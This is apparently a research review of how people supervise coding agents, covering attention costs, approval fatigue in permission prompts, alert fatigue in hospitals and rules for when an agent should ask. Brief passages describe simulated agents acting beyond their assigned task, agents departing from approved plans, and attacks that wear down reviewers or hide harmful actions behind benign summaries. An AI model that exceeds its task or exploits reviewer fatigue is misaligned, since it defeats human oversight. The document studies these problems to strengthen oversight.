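An operator who goes back to writing while a coding agent runs has to keep track of the document's argument and remember to check the agent, which may need something at any moment. Pu and colleagues describe this as two concurrent monitoring obligations, unlike an ordinary interruption, in which a person sets one task aside to deal with another. One participant in their experiment said, "Your vigilance is everywhere," and six of the 16 said they had to break off a side task to see whether the agent was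 stuck or needed them.

The experiment tested Sidecar, a chat panel next to the agent's own chat. Sidecar can read everything the agent does but cannot change the work. People can ask it questions, draft their next instruction, or view lists of decisions the agent has made and ideas to explore. Eight participants made short videos with an agent and eight built small web tools. Each participant did one task with Sidecar and one without, and could do whatever they normally would while waiting.

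| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Feeling of making progress during the wait (1 to 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Without the panel, people texted, shopped, read e-mail or answered questions from a manager, and ten of the 16 were not quite happy with how they had used the time. With the panel, they stayed and felt less scattered, but the work became more demanding. They welcomed some of the extra thinking, but the rest was effort to interpret suggestions and relate them to what the agent was doing, especially when the suggestions were too far ahead or came too quickly.

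Staying with the agent therefore reduces switching but does not make supervision easy. The experiment also does not show that a person could supervise more agents this way, because each participant had one task and Sidecar worked by keeping them next to it. An operator who wants to write a design document has the opposite aim. The waits were also just over a minute long, the participants all came from one company, and five of them thought the novelty had contributed to their interest. The finding that applies best to other settings is that leaving the agent is a strain. Operators who trust that a message will come whenever a session needs something can stop checking, but a stalled session sends no message, so some of the second obligation remains.

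### Is there such a thing as "AI brain fry"?

In a much larger study, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time employees of large US companies about mental fatigue from AI. The researchers work at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, they define brain fry as tiredness from using or supervising AI tools more than one's mind can cope with. Some workers reported a buzzing sensation or foggy thinking, along with headaches and slower decisions.

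About 14% of AI users surveyed said they had experienced "brain fry" at some point, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose tools needed little, according to figures relayed by Big Medium.

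Big Medium writes that heavy oversight "caused" the extra effort. One survey cannot establish that, since people in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and feel more tired for other reasons. BCG's own summary, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, states only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion, and adds that AI can spare people emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks. The 14% includes anyone who had ever felt this way, so it is also a weak guide to how common the problem is at any one time.

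The most often repeated result is that workers' ratings of how much AI helps their productivity peak at three tools. Workers rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, that AI had made them more productive. In Isarta's *Brain Fry*, which reproduces the chart, the average is 3.3 for people who use one tool at a time, 3.8 for two, 4.1 for three, and 3.7 for four or more. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, an interview with one of the researchers, extends this result to agents and warns that engineers who run five, ten or more are probably producing much worse work.

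The chart does not support that warning. It counts tools rather than sessions, so an operator running four Claude Code sessions would count as using one tool. It also shows how people rated their own productivity rather than the quality of their work, and even the group with four or more tools rated itself above the group with one. The groups also contain different people, who may have different jobs. Bedard and colleagues did link brain fry, which is mental fatigue, to more errors at work, but that finding does not link errors to the number of agents. The survey does not establish a safe number of agents, but it adds to the interviews with developers by showing that many people outside software also associate closer oversight of AI with fatigue.

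### Twenty agents and one reviewer

Some practitioners report large gains from running agents in parallel. Long and colleagues mention a report that projects took half the usual time with four agents, and a claim by the makers of Cursor that one engineer with a fleet of agents had shortened an 18-month migration. But in LeadDev's *The rise of coding with parallel agents* (2025), Olga Kundzich, a founder of the software company Moderne, says a developer can manage "a couple of parallel sessions at most". Her limit accounts for planning beforehand, answering questions along the way and checking the work at the end.

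Agents have improved a great deal since Kundzich said this, so her limit may be out of date for answering the questions agents ask as they work, but that seems less likely for checking what they produce. LeadDev also cites a study by Faros AI, which found that teams with AI assistants took 91% longer to review pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Developers produced more, but their companies did not become more productive. One agent can already write code faster than a person can read it. Long and colleagues cite estimates of 140 to 200 lines a minute for agents and 20 to 40 for a focused human reader.

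Software engineer Addy Osmani has made the same argument from his own experience. A person can run 20 agents and feel completely busy without getting 20 agents' worth of finished work, writes Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*. He compares the operator to the one part of a computer program that cannot run in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, that part limits how much faster the whole can become:

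speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Here n is the number of agents and s is the share of the work that has to pass through the operator. The report that four agents halved the time fits the formula if s is one third. In that case, 20 agents would make the work 2.7 times as fast, and no number of agents could make it three times as fast. One report is thin evidence for the value of s, which may vary between tasks, but the formula shows how four agents could help substantially while the next 16 add little.

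Osmani recommends running only as many agents as one can properly review, which he puts in the low single digits for most people, though he gives no measurements. He expects people who exceed the limit to review less carefully or accept code without forming their own opinion, so the number of finished tasks can keep rising while the operator understands less and less of the result. He writes that he has never felt more productive with his tools or more tired. By contrast, Fortune (2026) quotes another user who found that they finished less work because the tools fragmented their attention.

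The cloud arrangement with 20 sessions does not contradict this, because its tasks were small and isolated. Osmani also gives self-contained tasks to background agents and often checks them only at the end, but he does not try to run several hard problems at once, such as a strange bug or a decision about architecture. For the operator with the design document, the missing tests would suit a background session, but the slow page may not if finding its cause takes the same kind of concentration as the document.

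## Do people still judge well when requests keep coming?

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. It matters because permission requests protect the operator only if the operator would notice a bad one. In the payment session, the agent requests permission to install a library, then to run the tests, then to change a settings file. All three requests are harmless, as were the 40 before them.

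For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate. Yet 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Most apparently believe they can approve routine requests without much scrutiny and still catch the important ones.

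### Why people miss a dangerous request

One explanation is habituation, in which people pay less attention to something they have seen many times without consequence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research that found this effect for repeated warnings. Permission requests look alike, the button is always in the same place, and "yes" has been the right answer every time.

The other explanation is that people miss rare things. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) concerns tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. People missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect can be even larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's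 *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

Some of these misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing here" and give that answer before they have finished looking, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses more to mind wandering. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, so training does not remove the problem.

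The two explanations lead to different predictions. If habituation is the main cause, an operator should judge the first requests of the day well and later ones badly, and a break should help. If rarity is the main cause, the operator may do badly almost from the start and will improve only if a larger share of requests are dangerous.

A permission request also differs from a suitcase because the dangerous part may be invisible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but gave no useful idea of its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but allows whatever code is in the script, so even an alert operator could approve it.

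### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested people's judgement before it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

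The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind automatic approval blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures also give the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People added very little to the classifier. They stopped six of the 116 commands it let through, so using both reviewers would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

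Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with habituation, but habituation during the session cannot explain why testers missed so many early on. They may have done so because dangerous commands were rare, because they brought habits from earlier work, or because they did not understand the commands.

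People did much better in an experiment where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

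That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but rarity is only one possible reason. Yan's participants saw plain-language descriptions and made only 18 decisions. The actions were also milder. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would be happy with even if they hadn't asked for it.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

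Anthropic published its results in the article that announced the new default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The software developer Simon Willison, writing on his blog in August 2026, accepts that repeatedly asking people to approve actions does not make them safe. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that its models resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

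The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer protecting a real customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. We can't tell from the experiment which effect was larger.

Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. These users had something to lose, but they chose between manual approval and the classifier themselves, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the tasks they attempted. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

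The 97% approval rate for permission requests in ordinary use is weak evidence of how carefully people review them, because careful review and no review can both produce a high rate. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only those five will approve 99.5%.

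Anthropic compares the 3% rejection rate for permission requests with a 39% rate for plans, in which an agent describes what it intends to do before starting. The 39% rate is better evidence of attention, because people who simply click "yes" would approve plans too. But a plan gives users much more to disagree with, including its scope, order and choice of tools, and they may reject one just to have the agent revise it. The higher rate therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more dangerous steps in them.

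The fall from 17% to 5% could also reflect who was in the late group. People who approve requests without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so that group may contain more of them even if nobody's attention declined. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the dangerous command's timing was random. A better test would show every tester at least 50 requests and place the dangerous one at a random point for each person.

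These objections make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Even if having something at stake tripled people's catch rate, they would stop only 41% of dangerous commands.

### Five dangerous commands in 1,000 requests

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 permission requests, and five are dangerous. That proportion is an assumption, since the real one probably varies a great deal with the work. The catch rates from the experiment then give these averages:

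| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Requests a person answers for each catch |
|---|---|---|
| Person early in a session (17%) | 0.85 | 1,176 |
| Person on average (13.6%) | 0.68 | 1,471 |
| Person after 50 or more requests (5%) | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| Person who never makes a mistake | 5 | 200 |
| Classifier (89%) | 4.45 | – |

At ten seconds each, 1,471 answers take about four hours, not counting the time needed to get back to other work. The operator with the design document receives two permission requests an hour and would wait about 735 hours, on average, for the first catch. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, each catch would take over 7,000 answers. Carelessness accounts for only part of this workload, because even a perfect reviewer must answer 200 requests to stop one bad command.

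The table leaves out safe commands that the classifier may block, and some of those blocks will turn into questions for the operator. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the 995 safe commands, it would raise about ten false alarms, and at 5% about 50, both far below 1,000.

Referring more actions to an operator can make supervision less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the second gives the worse result. Each referral uses some of the person's attention, so the safest policy refers fewer actions than it could. The paper bases this conclusion on modelling and did not test it on people. The best number of referrals will depend on how quickly a real operator tires.

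An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to wear down a reviewer with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

### What hospitals learned about alerts

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the system may warn about an allergy, an overdose or a drug interaction. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Rates have stayed high since then. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision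 Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

Many of these overrides were good decisions. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the doctoral thesis by van der Sijs (2009) that includes the review, describes a study in which expert reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts. In three studies that tracked harm, adverse events followed between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts, and some of those events were not preventable. Doctors also distinguished between warnings, and in one hospital they overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts but 90% of alerts overall. A high override rate, like a high approval rate, may only mean that most alerts did not matter.

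*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why clinicians stop responding to alerts, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The records covered more than a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

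If simple habituation were responsible, a new reminder should work well at first and then lose its effect. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and saw this pattern in only one, for flu vaccination, where responses probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are a small sample, and an earlier study they cite found that responses to an alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Months of use in a clinic may also differ from 50 requests in one coding session. Still, the result suggests that asking less often, and not repeating questions the person has already answered, may help more than changing how the request looks.

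Removing irrelevant alerts helps, though perhaps only a little. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterward.

### Alarms that require an action

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have formal rules for alarms. Two widely used documents are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment. Both start from the principle that an alarm must require a timely response from the person who receives it. Anything that requires no response belongs in a log or on a display.

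Engineers then record the cause of each remaining alarm, the right response and the consequence of doing nothing. They rank the alarms by severity and by how soon someone must act, and only a small share should have the highest priority. Under the documents' target rates, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes over a long period is acceptable for one person in a control room.

In coding sessions, the first rule would silence progress reports, which need no answer. A request to delete a database would rank above a finished session, whose result can wait. A session could also stop asking about actions the operator can easily undo.

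Six messages an hour is one every ten minutes, but a control-room worker's job is to watch the plant, while the operator is trying to write. The operator's comfortable rate is therefore probably lower than the control-room worker's, and neither document was written for someone in the operator's position.

Hospitals found it hard to remove and rank alerts without causing other problems. In the thesis, van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists whether the hospital could turn off 24 frequently overridden alerts, and found limited opportunities to do so safely. Labeling alerts by seriousness left doctors better informed, but they overrode more of them. One operator with four sessions has an easier task, since nobody in another department depends on the same alerts.

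### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they call "oversight degrades the overseer". They begin with the moment of approval, when users have to do their own work while also following the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions. The agent produces all of this faster than anyone can read it, so people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

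Over time, people who delegate work get less practice at it and lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators of more capable systems are less prepared for the rare cases when they must take over.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident, easy-to-skim summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

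The experiments on rare targets and dangerous commands support the first part of this argument. The evidence for lost skills may not apply to supervising agents, because most of it comes from other kinds of automation and AI use. It includes a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, as Mitchell and colleagues say.

They propose six groups of remedies, some of which need more than one person:

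| Remedy | Example | Can a lone operator use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Write down your own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation | Yes, but each interruption takes longer |
| Decision design | Review a complete piece of work at once, after automatic checks | Yes |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors, or track whether reviews get shorter | Yes, if the software supports it |
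| Training and exercises | Regularly do the work without AI | Yes |
| Workload and scheduling | Take breaks, rotate tasks or work in shifts | Only partly, as shifts need a team |
| Role design | Give the review to someone who does not benefit from approval | No |

Planted errors have the most direct experimental support, but the results are mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested searches with a known target, after which people learned whether they had found it. These probe trials reduced misses, mainly for the kind of target that had been planted. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Those bursts also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast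 Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over using a second reader. Planting fake dangerous commands would also interrupt the operator more often.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way. Their reply may underestimate adaptation, since experienced Claude Code users already supervise differently from new ones. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation either. They also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

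### Fewer, larger decisions

Suppose the payment session would send 30 permission requests under the strictest settings. The operator could instead make three decisions: approve the plan, approve a change to the payment database, and review the finished code. Harmless steps in between would go ahead without a request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that major agent platforms are moving toward plans that people review in advance and warnings before irreversible actions.

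Filtering requests with software would address both causes of missed requests, because the operator would see fewer requests and a larger share of them would be dangerous. If software could reduce the 1,000 requests to 20 and keep all five dangerous ones, one in four would be dangerous. An operator who caught 60% of those, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, would stop three and answer about seven requests for each one stopped. Software is unlikely to sort requests that perfectly, so some dangerous requests would never reach the operator.

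In Yan's experiment, fewer requests did not always lead to better decisions. Participants in another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow it, ask first, or never do it. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two thirds of them. Yan compared whole designs, so the cause is unclear, but setting the rules may have made people feel already protected.

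In a third group, a model sent participants ten actions to approve or reject, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. Asking for approval therefore protects less than a ban, even when software has flagged the right action. If an operator would never want to allow an action, asking only creates a chance to approve it by mistake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said the same about full administrative control of the computer. A fixed rule can enforce such limits without sending a request.

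One weakness of plans is that an agent may depart from them when something goes wrong. If the new payment library fails to install, the agent may try one the operator never considered. A plan is also harder to judge than a single command, and interruptions harm complex decisions more than simple ones. But the operator can review a plan before turning to the design document, when there is no other work to interrupt.

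## When should an agent ask, and when should it decide alone?

Approving a plan settles the large decisions in advance, but an agent will still face questions the plan does not cover. Each time, it can ask the operator or go ahead on its best guess. Researchers worked out the logic of this choice in the 1990s for office software that had to judge whether its user wanted help.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

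*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's e-mail program. LookOut read each message its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. It filled in the appointment when it was confident and asked when it was less confident.

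To compare acting with doing nothing, Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. There are four outcomes, because the software either acts or does not, and the user either wanted the action or did not. Acting becomes the better choice once the probability that the user wants it passes a threshold, p*, at which both options have the same expected value. Solving his equations for that point gives:

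p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Harm is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing, and benefit is how much better a wanted action is. If the benefit of opening a wanted calendar is twice the harm of opening an unwanted one, LookOut should act whenever the probability that the user wants it is above one third. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold rises to 99%.

A coding agent has a task to finish, so it usually has to choose between asking and guessing. Horvitz wanted software to consider how much a needless dialogue would bother the user before starting one. By the same reasoning, an agent should ask when the answer is expected to prevent more loss than the interruption and delay would cause.

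ask if p × L × r > a + i + d

- p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong.
- L is the loss if it is wrong, including the time to find and undo the mistake and any damage that nobody can undo.
- r is the probability that the operator's answer prevents the mistake.
- a is the time the operator needs to read and answer the question.
- i is the interruption cost.
- d is the cost of delay, or the value of the work the session does not do while it waits.

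Horvitz wrote the rule in a different form and used utilities that run from zero to one. This section uses minutes of the operator's time because they are easier to picture.

### Three questions in operator-minutes

The figures below are illustrative. Each session waits 20 minutes for a reply. The operator values ten minutes of agent work as much as one minute of their own time, so each delay is equivalent to losing two of the operator's minutes.

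| | Name of a test file | Whether old orders still need refunds | Deleting payment records that have no backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the guess is wrong (p) | 30% | 40% | 1% |
| Loss if it is wrong (L) | 2 minutes | 60 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
| Chance the answer prevents the mistake (r) | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Expected loss avoided | 0.6 minutes | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Answering (a) | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
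| Interruption cost (i) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Delay (d) | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total cost of asking | 7.5 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Decision | Decide and record it | Ask | Always ask |

The agent should choose the file name itself and note the choice where the operator will see it later. Changing a bad name takes two minutes, which is less time than the operator would lose to the interruption. The payment session's question about refunds is worth asking even if the agent is fairly sure of the answer, because asking is the better choice as long as the chance of a wrong guess is above 15%.

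For the deletion, the calculation only just favours asking. The 14% catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused about that share of dangerous commands. With the 5% catch rate from late in a session, the expected loss avoided falls to five minutes, and the rule would let the agent delete the records without asking. An operator should not accept that result, because the estimates behind it are weak. An agent that has misunderstood which records it is about to delete will also underestimate the chance that it is wrong, and the loss may be far greater than 10,000 minutes. Asking takes only minutes, so a fixed rule that the agent must always ask before an irreversible deletion is safer than relying on the calculation.

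The agent can often do better by making the action reversible. Horvitz recommended that software limit the harm from poor guesses, and do less but do it correctly when it is unsure. If the payment session archives the records instead of deleting them, a mistake might take ten minutes to repair. The expected loss is then a tenth of a minute, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

### Asking later and working in the meantime

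An agent can also put a question aside and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. Suppose the payment session still has half an hour of other files to convert. It can send the refund question and keep converting, so it loses no time waiting for the answer. If the message is also timed to reach the operator between two paragraphs, the interruption cost might fall from five minutes to one. The total cost of asking would then be three minutes instead of nine.

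Deferring a question works only if the other files don't depend on the answer. If there is a 10% chance that the answer will force the agent to redo work that takes the operator 30 minutes to check, deferral adds an expected three minutes of the operator's time. Deferral still takes less of the operator's time here than interrupting, but not if the chance of redoing the work rises above 20%. An agent that defers a question should therefore start with the files least likely to depend on the answer.

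### What the agent has to estimate

The rule is easy to state and hard to apply, because nobody gives the agent the numbers.

To decide whether to ask, an agent has to estimate its own uncertainty. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether two models' stated probabilities matched how often they were right. They matched reasonably well when the models guessed which animal someone had in mind, but less well when they diagnosed diseases from conversations between doctors and patients. LookOut had an easier task than either of these, since it only had to recognise one goal and its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages sorted into relevant and irrelevant. A coding agent can be wrong about any part of a task, including parts it doesn't realise are uncertain.

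The agent also has to estimate the harm of a wrong guess. In experiments, researchers set this number in advance. Dong and colleagues, for example, gave one point for the right animal and ten for the right disease. The login session has no such figure for choosing the wrong repair, and the true loss depends on facts outside its workspace, such as how soon the team plans to release the code.

An agent deciding whether to ask has the least information about how busy the operator is. Horvitz thought software should model the user's attention and consider waiting for a less distracting moment, but LookOut worked inside the program its user was looking at. The payment session cannot see the design document or the questions the other three sessions are about to send, so each of the four may send a question that would be worth answering if it were the only one that hour.

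### Calculating what an answer is worth

Dong and colleagues turned the rule into a method that a language model can use without further training. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and finds the action with the highest expected value. Then, for each possible answer to each question it might ask, it updates the probabilities and recalculates the expected value of the best action. A question's value of information is the average improvement across its possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, then repeats the calculation.

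The login session shows how this differs from reducing uncertainty. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the operator would prefer the first repair and a 40% chance that they would prefer the second, and that the wrong choice would lose 60 minutes. Choosing the first then has an expected loss of 24 minutes. Asking which repair the operator prefers removes that loss, so the answer is worth 24 minutes. The agent could instead ask which browser most customers use. If one answer would raise the first repair's chance to 70% and the other would lower it to 55%, the agent would choose the first repair either way, so the answer would be worth nothing even though the agent would have learned something.

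Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information method on two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One test mixed the animal game with the medical diagnoses. In another, the agent predicted which of three flights a person would choose, and in a third it bought products from a vague request. The researchers compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the alternatives to each condition and did not tune the method.

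Its weakness appeared when questions became expensive. These are Gemini's scores on the mixed test of animals and diagnoses, after subtracting the cost of the questions:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions every time) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
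| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The largest gain, 1.36 points, came from the middle of this cost range, although Dong and colleagues describe the setting as high-cost. At the highest cost, the agent would have done better by asking nothing. It probably overestimated the value of the answers, as one would expect from a model with poorly calibrated probabilities. Interrupting an operator who is busy with a design document is disruptive, so the highest-cost part of the table matters most for remote supervision.

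The test was also simpler than a coding task. The questions had a fixed set of possible answers, and each counted as the same burden on the person, regardless of its length or timing. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that modelling a person's mental load is an open problem, and that their method could incorporate a better estimate of this burden if one became available.

Other researchers train models to ask for clarification. Dong and colleagues describe several projects that do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. They object that such training is often specific to one task and needs a carefully built simulation. Another drawback is that a habit acquired in training is harder to adjust than a cost per question, which is a number the operator could change to get few questions on a writing day and more on a quiet one.

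### A cap on questions

An operator who doubts all these estimates can set an interruption budget, which caps the number of optional questions an agent may ask in one task. The budget treats the operator's attention as a limited resource, like money or computing time. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists the allocation of attention as the problem that agents add to oversight, which used to centre on commands.

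*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of one, two and three questions with eight models, from Llama 3.3 to GPT-6 Astra. The agents handled 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecommunications and online shopping. Another model played the customer, opening with a general request and giving details only when the agent asked. For example, a shopper looking for milk might not mention the package size or a price limit at first. Once an agent had used up its budget, the software blocked further optional questions and told it to continue with what it knew.

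Counting questions treats a quick, necessary one like a confusing, pointless one, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated an attention cost. Each question costs one unit, plus a surcharge for reading effort and another for being avoidable:

cost = 1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10)

A model scored each question from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for value. Each question cost 1 unit, plus the fraction of the available points it missed on each scale. A question with 16 for readability and 8 for value therefore cost 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4 units. A question with zero on both scales cost 3 units, the maximum.

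| Budget | Attention cost saved | Share of task reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The comparison is with agents that had no limit on questions, which asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per task. Task reward is the benchmark's score for the outcome. Agents that could ask nothing scored 35.4 points out of 100, against 49.4 for agents with unlimited questions, so asking added 14 points. A budget of one question lost half of that gain. The share of reward kept makes budgets look better than they are because it includes the points agents earn without asking, so the last column is a fairer measure.

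Still, a budget removed the less useful questions. Those beyond the third added 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the average. Anyone who would give up more than two points of reward to save a unit of attention is better off with a budget of three questions. Merely telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention used by only 16%.

How many questions to allow depends on the task and the model. In online shopping, allowing one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a single message could request several details. In the other three domains, it kept between 20% and 35%. In a separate test on research questions, where users held up to 20 clues, limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16% and lowered the score from 32.7 to 29.6. In telecommunications, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them,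 while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents that ask well should be allowed more questions.

These results don't apply directly to an operator who is away. The customers were simulated, and the questions came up during a conversation, when the customer had nothing else to do. The base penalty of one unit per message therefore includes no resumption lag, and no session sat idle waiting for a reply. If interruptions are more disruptive than this, sending one fewer message matters more than perfect readability. The formula assigns a total penalty of 2 units to two separate ideal questions, and 1.4 to one message that combines them with a readability of 12. If the base penalty were five units, the totals would be 10 and 5.4.

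A budget also doesn't limit permission requests. Zhang and colleagues exempted exchanges that the company's rules required, such as identity checks and confirmations before a booking, and these outnumbered the optional questions. Counting each as one unit would reduce the savings to between 17% and 38%. The exemption is sensible, since an agent that has used up its questions on file names should still be able to ask about an irreversible deletion. But an operator who mostly receives permission requests will gain little from a budget.

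### Questions the operator has already answered

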